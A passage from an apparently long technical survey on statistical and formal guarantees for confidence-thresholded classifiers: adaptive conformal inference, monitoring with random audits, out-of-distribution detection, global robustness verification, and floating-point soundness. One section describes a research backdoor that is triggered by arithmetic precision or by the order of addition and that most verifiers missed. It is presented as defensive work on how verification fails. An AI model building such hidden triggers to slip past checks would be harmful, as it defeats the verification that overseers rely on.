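In practice the method can do much better than these bounds. Barber and colleagues tested it on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of cases and the weighted version 89.0%, with somewhat wider intervals. On a randomly shuffled copy of the data, both covered close to 90%. Barber and colleagues warn that an additive loss of coverage can be serious when the target error is very low. At a 99% target, a shortfall of one point doubles the failure rate. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on their bound to control kinds of error other than missed coverage.

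### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès don't try to describe the shift at all. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, corrects itself after each case. Let err<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the prediction set for case *t* missed the true answer, and 0 otherwise. The method builds the set with a working failure rate α<sub>t</sub> and then updates it:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

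A miss lowers α<sub>t</sub>, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it a little. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. For every possible sequence of cases,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The guarantee holds because α<sub>t</sub> can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, so α<sub>t</sub> rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α<sub>t</sub> falls. This keeps the number of misses close to its target. The proof requires no assumptions about the data or the quality of the network. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) builds the sets differently but has the same guarantee because it uses the same update.

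With a 1% target and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the right-hand side is 199/*T*. The failure rate could still be as high as 3.0% after 10,000 cases and 1.2% after 100,000.

The guarantee also allows a long run of failures after enough successes. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses a version that adjusts the threshold directly, which is easy to adapt to the hospital. With the same step size, the threshold rises by 0.00495 after each wrongly cleared scan and falls by 0.00005 after any other scan. If it starts at 0.98, the number of wrongly cleared scans never exceeds 1% of all scans by more than 5, whichever patients arrive.

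Suppose the hospital first screens 10,000 healthy students and makes no errors, so the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.48. Then an outbreak brings in patients whose scans are abnormal but score 0.95 for "normal". Because the error-free period lowered the threshold, the system clears 95 of these patients in a row before the threshold rises above 0.95. These 95 errors are 0.94% of the 10,095 scans, so the joint error is still below 1%.

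Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a non-adaptive version fell far short of the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to it. However, they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so a month of poor coverage could go unnoticed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods, but turning them into a bound on the failure rate at a given moment requires that rate to vary smoothly with α<sub>t</sub>.

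Even on stable data, a constant step size moves the threshold after every case, so the error rate keeps fluctuating. Gui and colleagues study how much of this fluctuation is unavoidable. They require the average failure rate after *T* cases to be within a constant times *T*<sup>−β</sup> of its target, for every possible sequence. For β up to 1/2, they construct a method that meets this requirement and, on stable data, has cumulative error of the same order as ordinary split conformal prediction. For larger β, every method that meets the requirement must do worse than that on stable data. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has β = 1, the tightest control they consider.

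### Monitoring for harmful shifts

A hospital can also keep its threshold and watch for a rise in the error rate. It can't just repeat an ordinary statistical test every month, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each test, as it does when the hospital tries many thresholds.

Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this with a lower bound on the current error rate that holds at all times at once. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first time *t* when

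$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where *L*<sub>t</sub> is the lower bound, *U*<sub>0</sub> is an upper bound on the error rate in the calibration population, and ε is the increase the hospital will tolerate. If the error rate never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, however often anyone looks. Shifts that don't increase the errors cause no more alarms than this. If the population keeps changing, the guarantee applies to the average error rate since monitoring began.

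Hoeffding's inequality is again too loose. With 1,000 cleared calibration scans and half of a 5% δ, it puts *U*<sub>0</sub> 4.3 percentage points above the observed error rate, so the monitor would probably never detect a rise to 3.9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that adapt to the variance.

#### A detection delay in numbers

The monitor can also use a fixed limit, such as the hospital's 1% target, and a simple bet is then enough. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and updates it each time a radiologist checks a cleared scan. It multiplies the capital by 3.9 if the scan was abnormal, and by 0.961/0.99, or about 0.97, if it was normal. Each factor is the probability of that result at an error rate of 3.9% divided by its probability at 1%. The hospital raises an alarm if the capital reaches 20. As long as the true error rate is at most 1%, the capital doesn't grow on average,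 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

Four errors among the first 86 checked scans are enough to bring the capital to the required 20. If the error rate is 3.9% from the start, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.0245 per check. It has to reach ln 20, or 3.0, and the last error can make it overshoot by at most ln 3.9, or 1.36. The average delay is therefore between 3.0/0.0245 and 4.36/0.0245, or roughly 120 to 180 checked scans. A smaller rise takes longer to detect, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a delay that depends inversely on the size of the rise. If the error rate rises only to 2%, a bet tuned to that rate needs an average of about 770 to 940 checks.

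A monitor that has run for a long time reacts more slowly to a rise in the error rate. After 1,000 checks at the hospital's normal error rate of 0.6%, the capital is typically below one billionth, and a jump to 3.9% takes about 1,000 more checks to detect. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. This weakens the false-alarm guarantee, because some test will eventually raise a false alarm, and the hospital can only control how long that takes on average. For that average to be at least 10,000 checks, a test must raise an alarm only when its capital reaches 10,000, instead of 20. The average delay after a jump to 3.9% is then at most about 430 checks.

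*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses bets of this kind to monitor the current error rate instead of the average since the start. The method tracks many candidate thresholds at once and drops each one when the evidence against it is strong enough. If none remain, the model needs an update.

### Accepted cases have no labels

These delays are counted in checked scans, but nobody checks the cleared scans, and the deferred ones provide no information about errors among them. Adaptive conformal inference has the same problem, since each update depends on whether the last output was right. Some patients with a missed abnormality will come back when their symptoms get worse, but this may take months, and others will go elsewhere.

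The hospital therefore has to send a random sample of cleared scans to a radiologist. The next table uses the delay of 120 to 180 checks for a rise to 3.9%.

| Share of cleared scans audited | Extra readings per 10,000 scans | Scans cleared before the alarm | Abnormal scans among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 140 | 6,100 to 8,900 | 240 to 350 |
| 10% | 700 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 50 to 70 |
| 100% | 7,000 | 120 to 180 | 5 to 7 |

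Auditing every scan would catch the shift fastest, but the classifier would then save no work. The audited scans must also be chosen at random, because if staff choose scans that look suspicious, the observed rate is a poor estimate of the rate among the rest. The hospital may audit a larger share of the scans near the threshold, but it must then weight each result by one over the probability of choosing that scan.

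Radiologists also miss some abnormalities during audits. If they recognise only 70% of those among cleared scans, a true error rate of 3.9% appears to be 2.7%, and the same bet needs about 360 to 530 checks instead of 120 to 180.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small number of true labels by adding labels from another model. In the hospital, a second network could read all the cleared scans, while a radiologist reads a random sample of *n* and leaves *N* unaudited. Let ℓ be 1 if the radiologist finds an error and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ̃ be the second network's verdict on the same question. The estimated error rate is

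$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\text{unaudited}}\tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}}\big(\ell_i-\eta\,\tilde\ell_i\big).$$

The second sum corrects the network's mistakes, so the estimate is right on average however bad the network is. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the network. Suppose η is 1, there are many unaudited scans, and the true error rate is 3.9%. If the second network flags 80% of the abnormal cleared scans and 1% of the normal ones, the hospital needs less than half as many audits as it would without the network to get the same precision. If the network instead flags 5% of the normal ones, the estimate is less precise than one from the audits alone. Zhang and colleagues adjust η as data come in, using only past data so that the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

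Zhang and colleagues also discuss methods that use no true labels but need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration to limit false alarms. They consider those assumptions hard to check.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Audits reveal a shift only after it has caused errors. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch shifts earlier. It scores each input for unfamiliarity and defers inputs that score above a threshold. The detector is therefore another learned component with a confidence threshold, and it needs its own error bounds.

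Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans are of an unfamiliar kind, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the ordinary ones. It catches 90 unfamiliar scans, misses 10, and unnecessarily sends 495 ordinary scans to the radiologist. If the classifier wrongly clears all 10 missed scans, the selective error rises by about 0.14 percentage points.

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use a detector's error rates to estimate how common unfamiliar inputs really are:

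$$\text{share of unfamiliar inputs} = \frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

In the example, the detector flags 5.85% of scans, and the formula gives (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5), or exactly 1%. But if the false-alarm rate has risen unnoticed from 5% to 6%, the estimate becomes 2.2%. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues combine this estimate with the network's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs to predict its overall accuracy without labels. Across five datasets, the prediction was typically wrong by 1 to 10 percentage points. This was better than assuming that accuracy would stay the same as in testing, but errors of that size are too large for monitoring a 1% target.

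The detection rate itself comes from collected examples of unfamiliar inputs. A statistical bound on it assumes that future unfamiliar inputs will resemble those examples, which is the same assumption that failed for the classifier. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, states that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. He describes a network that learned six classes of small photographs and then received images from four new classes. Its internal representation placed many of the new images among the clusters of known ones, because the network had learned only the features it needed to tell the six classes apart. A detector that relies on that representation can't recognise those images as new, and a second detector to catch the first one's mistakes would also need a threshold and a calibration sample. Random audits avoid this regress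 because they can check a scan without first recognising it as unusual, but they reveal errors on unfamiliar scans only after the system has cleared some of them.

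## Proving a property for every input above the threshold

Reweighting, monitoring and audits are all attempts to repair a statistical bound after the population has changed. A logical guarantee still holds after such a change because it covers every input in a region, regardless of how often each one occurs. The hard part is finding a property that is both worth proving and simple enough for a computer to prove. One candidate, which several groups have worked on since 2024, is that a small change to an input the system accepts should not change the output.

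### From one input to every input

A network is locally robust at a single input *x*₀, with tolerance ε, if it gives every input within distance ε of *x*₀ the same class as *x*₀. Distance usually means the largest change to any one number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. A hospital could run a verifier on each of its calibration scans, but the results would not cover the next patient's scan.

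Only a network that always gives the same answer can meet this requirement for every input. If a classifier labels one scan "normal" and another "abnormal", a series of blended images can lead from the first to the second, with no pixel changing by more than ε at each step. The label must change between two consecutive images in the series, and those two images violate the requirement.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the confidence threshold to get around this. They require consistency only near inputs with a high score:

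$$\text{for all } x, x':\quad \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; s(x) > t \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x').$$

As before, *f*(*x*) is the output, *s*(*x*) is its softmax score and *t* is the threshold. The property allows the label to change within the blended sequence, as long as every accepted image is more than ε from the change. In the hypothetical hospital, where the threshold is 0.98, this means that no cleared scan is within ε of one that the classifier labels "abnormal".

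In a fairness variant of the definition, the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and agree on everything else up to a tolerance. If the property holds, changing the attribute never changes a confident output.

### The symmetric version

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that this definition is often too strict. Suppose a network is 95% confident that a photograph shows a dog, and changing a few pixels turns the answer into "cat" with a score of 0.60. If the threshold is 0.80, the system defers the altered photograph and nobody acts on the wrong answer. The 2024 definition still counts this as a violation. The symmetric definition counts a pair as a violation only if the system would accept both inputs:

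$$\text{for all } x, x':\quad \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon,\; s(x) > t \;\text{ and }\; s(x') > t \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x').$$

The paper shows the difference with a network whose input is a single number *x*. Its raw output is *x* for class 0 and always 0 for class 1, so the score for class 0 is 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). At a threshold of 0.75, the system accepts inputs above about 1.0986 as class 0 and inputs below about −1.0986 as class 1, and it defers everything in between. If ε is 1.5, the symmetric property holds because two accepted inputs of different classes are always more than 2.19 apart. The 2024 property fails because the system accepts 1.1 as class 0, while −0.4, which is exactly 1.5 away, belongs to class 1 with a score of 0.60.

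The 2024 definition requires a margin of ε on each side of the boundary between the classes, while the symmetric one requires a total gap of ε. In this example, with ε at 1.5, the 2024 definition holds only for thresholds of about 0.82 or more, and the symmetric one only for thresholds of about 0.68 or more.

The symmetric version suits deferral best when a system acts on several classes and the danger is that it takes opposite actions on nearly identical inputs. It suits the invented hospital less clearly, because that system acts only on "normal". The argument about the dog treats the accepted image as the original and the deferred one as the altered copy, but the deferred image can also be the original. For example, the classifier could label a scan with a tumour "abnormal" with a score of 0.60, and the system could then clear a noisy copy of it. The 2024 property rules this out, but the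 symmetric property does so only if the original scored above 0.98 for "abnormal".

### Searching for a counterexample

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues tried to prove their property by showing that no inputs violate it. They made two copies of the network, one with input *x* and the other with input *x*′. They then used a verifier called Marabou to search for a pair of inputs within ε of each other for which the first copy's score is above the threshold and the two copies output different classes. Marabou either finds such a pair or proves that none exists. It needs a separate query for each class that the first copy might output.

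Marabou can only handle functions made of straight pieces. Most of a typical network qualifies, because its units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. Softmax is curved, so the researchers had to enclose it between simpler functions. Let *z*<sub>i</sub> be the raw output for class *i*, *m* the largest raw output among the other classes, *n* the number of classes, and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>). Then

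$$\sigma\big(z_i - m - \ln(n-1)\big) \;\le\; \text{softmax}_i \;\le\; \sigma(z_i - m).$$

The paper has a plus sign before the logarithm, but its derivation gives a minus. The researchers then approximated the curve σ to within 0.005 using 35 straight segments.

With two classes, the logarithm is zero and the two bounds coincide. With three classes they can differ by up to 0.17, and with five by up to 0.33. To certify a threshold, the method must subtract the maximum gap from it and run the search at the lower value. The proof also requires the lower value to be at least 0.5, so with five classes the method cannot certify any threshold below about 0.84.

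A property that holds at one threshold also holds at every higher one, so a binary search can find the lowest threshold at which the method can prove the property. The search starts at 0.5, tries 0.75 if that fails, and continues until it has found the threshold to the nearest 0.05. For a test network that sorted loan applicants in the German Credit dataset into good and bad risks, the search took 45 seconds and found a threshold of 0.75. Below 0.7, Marabou found counterexamples.

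Another network, with three output classes, predicted reoffending from the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants. When gender was the sensitive attribute, Marabou found counterexamples to fairness at every threshold. For ethnicity, it found a counterexample at 0.99, but at 0.999 it reported a proof of fairness after nearly three hours.

That last proof is doubtful. With three classes, a search at a threshold of 0.999 certifies only thresholds above 1.17, which no input can reach. If 0.999 is instead the threshold after the correction, the search ran at about 0.83. The paper reports a counterexample for this network with a true score of 0.969 and a lower bound of at least 0.93, so that search should have found it.

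### TwoSafe

The 2024 method handles only very small networks (the four in the paper had up to 50 neurons each). The 2026 paper presents TwoSafe, a tool that can handle networks with several hundred ReLUs by tracking the difference between the two runs.

The paper's running example shows why this helps. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1. One ReLU receives their sum, another receives their difference, and the output is the sum of the two results. The true output lies between 0 and 2, but the paper's approximate calculation gives a range of 0 to 3, so a tool that analysed each copy separately could conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 3. If each input differs by at most 0.1 between the copies, the number entering each ReLU differs by at most 0.2. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4.

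TwoSafe does this calculation with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points you can reach by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. The linear steps in a network turn one zonotope exactly into another. A ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative adds one more direction to cover the approximation error. TwoSafe passes three zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for the difference.

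The inputs need some care at the start. If the two copies shared all their directions, their inputs would be identical. If they shared none, the tool would forget that the inputs are close. For an input between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.1, TwoSafe writes

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad x' = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* each lie between −1 and 1. The shared number *a* keeps the inputs together, while *b* and *c* let them differ by up to 0.1. Athavale and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that this covers exactly the pairs that are within 0.1 of each other.

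TwoSafe avoids softmax at the output. A score above 0.99 requires the winning class to lead every other class by more than 4.6 in raw output, so the tool uses linear programming to look for a point where one class has this lead in the first copy and another class has it in the second. With two classes, having this lead is equivalent to scoring above 0.99. With five, a lead of 4.6 over each of the other four guarantees a score of only 0.96, so the tool must also rule out some pairs with scores between 0.96 and 0.99, though this gap is much smaller than an error of 0.33.

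If no such point exists, the property holds for the whole set of inputs. If TwoSafe finds a possible violation, it runs the real network on that pair to check. When the result is neither a proof nor a real violation, TwoSafe splits the set in two by halving the range of *a*, *b* or *c*, then tries again. Halving the range of *a* gives two overlapping input ranges, from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, so every close pair lies within at least one. If TwoSafe cut the input range at 0.5 instead, the inputs 0.48 and 0.52 would land in different halves and it would never compare them.

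#### Results on three networks

The best-known test network is from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It receives five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and chooses among five advisories. The table also includes a network with 80 ReLUs that classifies particles at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and one with 500 ReLUs that recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor measurements. The time limit was two hours.

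| Network | Distance ε | Threshold | 2024 property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
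| Activities | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7 s |

A higher threshold usually makes the proof faster because it leaves fewer pairs to rule out. For the symmetric property on ACAS Xu, TwoSafe needed 2,838 splits at a threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 at 0.6. The older method ran out of memory on the activity network and timed out on ACAS Xu for the 2024 property.

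The activity network is the largest of the three, but TwoSafe never had to split the network's inputs to complete a proof, so the number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. One likely reason this network needed no splitting is that its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which other researchers have found makes verification easier.

The distances and the networks are both small. Each measurement in the activity network runs from −1 to 1, so a distance of 0.01 is 0.5% of its range, and most thresholds already cause problems at that distance. An X-ray classifier may receive a million pixels and have millions of weights, and nothing in these results suggests that TwoSafe could handle a network that large.

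### Logic gates and other approaches

Another option is to choose a network that is easier to verify. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) replace the usual units with logic gates, each of which computes a function such as AND or XOR on two inputs that are either 0 or 1. Each gate's function is learned during training. The network predicts the class with the most outputs equal to 1, and the confidence score is that class's share of all the outputs equal to 1. If 90 outputs are 1 for the predicted class and 10 for the others, the score is 0.9.

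Such a network is a logical formula, so there is no softmax to approximate. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of zeros and ones makes a formula true, can check exactly whether a counterexample exists. Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets, including German Credit, COMPAS and a version of a census dataset with five income classes. When the property was fairness, the solver found the lowest safe threshold for almost all the networks within eight hours. The exceptions were among the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer, most of which timed out.

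The networks were about as accurate as the conventional ones from 2024, or more accurate, though COMPAS required more than 100 gates per layer. Numerical inputs lose detail because the method sorts each one into one of at most 20 ranges. When Kresse and colleagues tried to repeat the 2024 experiments, they sometimes measured times in minutes where the original paper reported less than a minute. They corresponded with the original researchers but could not find the cause, so those published times may be unreliable.

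*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) treats finding the lowest safe threshold as an optimisation problem. Its tool, VHAGaR, computes upper and lower bounds on this threshold and can be stopped at any time. After three hours, the bounds were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for an earlier tool. These figures must refer to raw outputs, since softmax scores never exceed 1. With two classes, a gap of 1.9 could mean the lowest safe softmax threshold is anywhere between 0.94 and 0.99.

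*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer tool, SABRE, to prove, without a confidence threshold, that a chosen output changes by at most a fixed amount whenever two inputs are close. Proving this for every raw output would also prove the threshold properties for high enough thresholds. If no raw output can change by more than 1, no class's lead over another can change by more than 2, so the 2024 property holds for thresholds of 0.88 or more and the symmetric one for thresholds of 0.73 or more.

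SABRE also tracks differences between two runs, but it splits an undecided problem by picking a unit and considering separately the cases where the unit's input is larger in the first run and where it is larger in the second. Fukuda and colleagues tried it on 230 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of seven minutes each. An earlier tool that never splits solved 42 of them, and SABRE solved another 67. Splitting on whether a unit is on or off in a single run, as most verifiers do, solved at most 12 more than the earlier tool. Fukuda and colleagues' proofs for image networks cover only pairs of images close to a given example, which leaves out most possible images.

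### Consistent but wrong

Like the brightness property for X-rays, these properties don't depend on the true answer, so a network that gives every input the same class always passes. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so a network that called everyone a good risk would be right 70% of the time and would pass every robustness and fairness test. The network that Athavale and colleagues verified in 2024 was right 71% of the time.

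A network can also be wrong in only one region. Suppose the X-ray classifier gives a "normal" score of 0.999 to a scan with a large tumour and to every image within ε of it. The system clears them all, and the property holds for that scan because no image within ε of it gets a different label. The property can therefore be easier to verify in a wide region of confident mistakes than in a narrow one.

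For the same reason, the hospital can infer little from the proof about the error rate on slightly altered scans. Suppose it proves the 2024 property at 0.98. If the system clears an altered scan, the hospital knows that the classifier would have labelled the original "normal", but not that the original would have scored above 0.98. In the invented table, 430 of every 10,000 scans are abnormal and score above 0.90 for "normal". The proof doesn't rule out that a small alteration gets all of them cleared, which would be a joint error of 4.3%. To keep the original error bound, the hospital would need the stricter check from the discussion of distribution shift, which clears a scan only if every image within the allowed distance scores above the threshold.

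A proof of consistency guarantees that no change to an image within the proven distance, whether from tampering or sensor noise, can turn one confident answer into another confident answer. A statistical bound from ordinary scans offers no protection against deliberately chosen alterations.

### Thresholds that no input reaches

If no input scores above the threshold, both properties are vacuously true, because no input can violate them. Athavale and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 but argued that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. That is a fair point about network design, but readers of the proof still need to know whether it covers any inputs.

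The German Credit result may well be vacuous, meaning that it covers no applicants. The paper states that the network is robust for all input distances at a threshold of 0.75. Suppose "all distances" includes the distance between any two applicants. In that case, an applicant who scored above 0.75 would have to share a class with every other applicant. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network outputs both classes, so no applicant could score above 0.75. The tested distances go up to 1.0, so whether this argument applies depends on how the inputs were scaled.

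TwoSafe quickly checks whether any inputs reach the required confidence by running the network on the centres of its zonotopes. It found such inputs for the particle and activity networks but none for ACAS Xu. Athavale and colleagues report this and keep the result because ACAS Xu is a standard benchmark. The ACAS Xu proof also covers only part of the input space. After scaling, two of the five input variables have ranges of width 1, while the other three have widths of only 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05. The 182-second proof may therefore apply to no inputs, but it still shows that TwoSafe can complete the calculation on a deep network.

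Kresse and colleagues tested for vacuity more thoroughly, using the SAT solver to check whether any input reaches the lowest safe threshold it found. For fairness, at least one input always did. For robustness on the two-class census dataset, none did when numerical inputs could move by four or five of their ranges, so the guarantee covered no inputs.

A hospital can rule out vacuity without a solver by finding a single calibration scan above the threshold. The acceptance rate is more informative. If the system accepts 70% of calibration scans, the proof is relevant to most of the hospital's patients, but if it accepts only 0.1%, the proof is nearly useless even though it isn't vacuous.

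### High confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that these networks can be highly confident on inputs unlike anything in their training data, so a threshold can fail to defer them. Under a mild condition on the weights, when all the numbers in almost any input are multiplied by a growing factor, the score of one class tends to 1.

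The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear in each.

1. An input that moves outwards in a straight line crosses only finitely many of these regions. After some point it stays in the same region forever.
2. In that region, each raw output changes at a constant rate.
3. Unless two classes share the highest rate exactly, one class pulls ahead and its lead grows without limit. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a score that approaches 1.

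Suppose the raw outputs of two classes start equal and grow by 0.03 and 0.01 per unit of distance. After 230 units, they differ by 4.6 and the score is 0.99. After 345 units, the score is 0.999. Every threshold below 1 therefore accepts some inputs that are arbitrarily far from the data. Hein and colleagues point out that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option can detect these inputs.

A consistency proof would not detect them either. As the lead grows, small changes to the input become less likely to change the class, so in most directions the network is both confident and consistent far from the data, where its answer has no basis in anything it learned.

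The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. A network can still be confident about images unlike any it was trained on. Hein and colleagues reduced this confidence by training networks to have low confidence on random noise, including the nearby image on which the network was most confident. This also lowered confidence on photographs from unrelated datasets, but these results come from tests, not a proof. They did prove that radial basis function networks, another type of classifier, give nearly equal scores to all classes far from the data. They called a similar result for ordinary neural networks an important open problem.

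### Rules that engineers can state outright

ACAS Xu is also the classic benchmark for a stronger kind of property. Since 2017, researchers have checked its networks against rules about what the advisory should be. One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. Engineers can write this rule down exactly because the inputs are physical quantities such as distance, angle and speed, and the dangerous situations are ranges of those quantities.

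Such a rule is easier to check than a statement about pairs because it needs only one copy of the network. Checking it also reveals confident mistakes. For example, a network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be consistent but would break the rule. If the system has a confidence threshold, the engineers can limit the rule to accepted inputs, since the fallback handles the others.

The strength of such a proof depends on the rules that engineers think to write. Several rules can still leave most of the input space uncovered, and a rule for one region does not prevent a bad advisory in another. A proof of consistency can cover the whole input space, but it does not establish which advisory is right.

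A hospital has no such rule for tumours, but it could require that the system never clear an image that is almost entirely black or white, or one in which part of the expected picture is blank. These images are easy to define by pixel ranges, and anyone could recognise an error on them. The proof would then concern whether the system's output is correct, though the verifier would still have to handle a network of realistic size.

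## Whether the proof covers the program that runs

A proof that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in a dangerous position usually applies to a mathematical function computed with exact arithmetic. The deployed program rounds after almost every step. Their outputs usually agree closely, but a guarantee over all inputs must also hold for the inputs where they don't.

### How rounding moves a score across the threshold

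Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and the gap between a network's two raw outputs is the sum of 3.6, 100 and −100. The exact gap is 3.6, which gives a score of 0.973, so at a threshold of 0.98 the system should defer. Adding from left to right, the computer gets 103.6, rounds it to 104 and subtracts 100. The computed gap is 4, which gives a score of 0.982, so the system clears the scan. If the computer adds 100 and −100 first, it gets 3.6 and the system defers.

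Real computers keep about seven digits in single precision and sixteen in double precision, so the errors are normally far smaller. But the order of addition still matters, and that order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images the program handles at once.

For the invented hospital, rounding has a negligible effect on the error rate. If rounding shifts scores by at most a millionth and the scores are spread evenly between the thresholds in the table, about one scan in 55,000 has a score close enough to 0.98 for rounding to move it across that threshold. The statistical bounds need no correction, provided the hospital scores its calibration scans with the same program and hardware it will use on patients. Rounding is a bigger problem for a logical guarantee, because a single scan can violate it.

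### A backdoor that every verifier missed

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested whether verifiers detect when a program behaves differently from the exact network. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy and added a backdoor that makes nearly all its answers wrong when triggered by a property of the computer rather than of the image.

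One trigger calculates 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup>. The answer is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which has too few digits to store 2<sup>24</sup> + 1. Another adds 512 ones to a huge number and then subtracts that number. The result is 512 if the ones are added together first, but 0 if the sum starts with the huge number, because each 1 is then lost to rounding. A result of 0 activates the backdoor.

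The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of them.

| Trigger | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Different precision from the verifier's | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues tried eight combinations of library, processor and batch size. The hardest trigger did not go off in any of them, so they did not observe that failure, though it is possible. The easier triggers did go off. With the easiest one, using PyTorch on a graphics processor, accuracy was 98.11% when the program handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when it handled one.

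This also matters for statistical bounds. A hospital that scored its calibration scans in batches of ten but its patients one by one could get an excellent bound for a classifier that is useless in practice. Every verifier detected that particular trigger, so the logical check would have revealed the problem even though the calibration sample did not.

The experiment shows that one can't infer the largest possible rounding effect from typical inputs. Somebody has to build such a backdoor on purpose, though, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks behave this way. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier using interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number, covers the deployed program if it copies that program's precision, rounding and order of addition exactly. The guarantee doesn't hold if the order can vary, and they suspect that finding the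 worst order is computationally intractable. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a promising alternative.

If engineers can prove that rounding changes each class's score by at most η, they can partly account for rounding by adding a margin to the threshold. They prove the symmetric property at *t* − η and run the system at *t*. Any two inputs that the program accepts then have exact scores above *t* − η, so the proof applies to them. The 2024 property requires a further margin because its second input may be so close to the boundary between classes that rounding alone changes its label.

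### A certifier with a proof about its own code

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe a certifier they wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. They proved that if the certifier approves an output, the network assigns the same class to every input within distance ε of the original. Distance is the straight-line distance over all pixels, so for a digit image of 784 pixels, an ε of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or every pixel by about 0.011.

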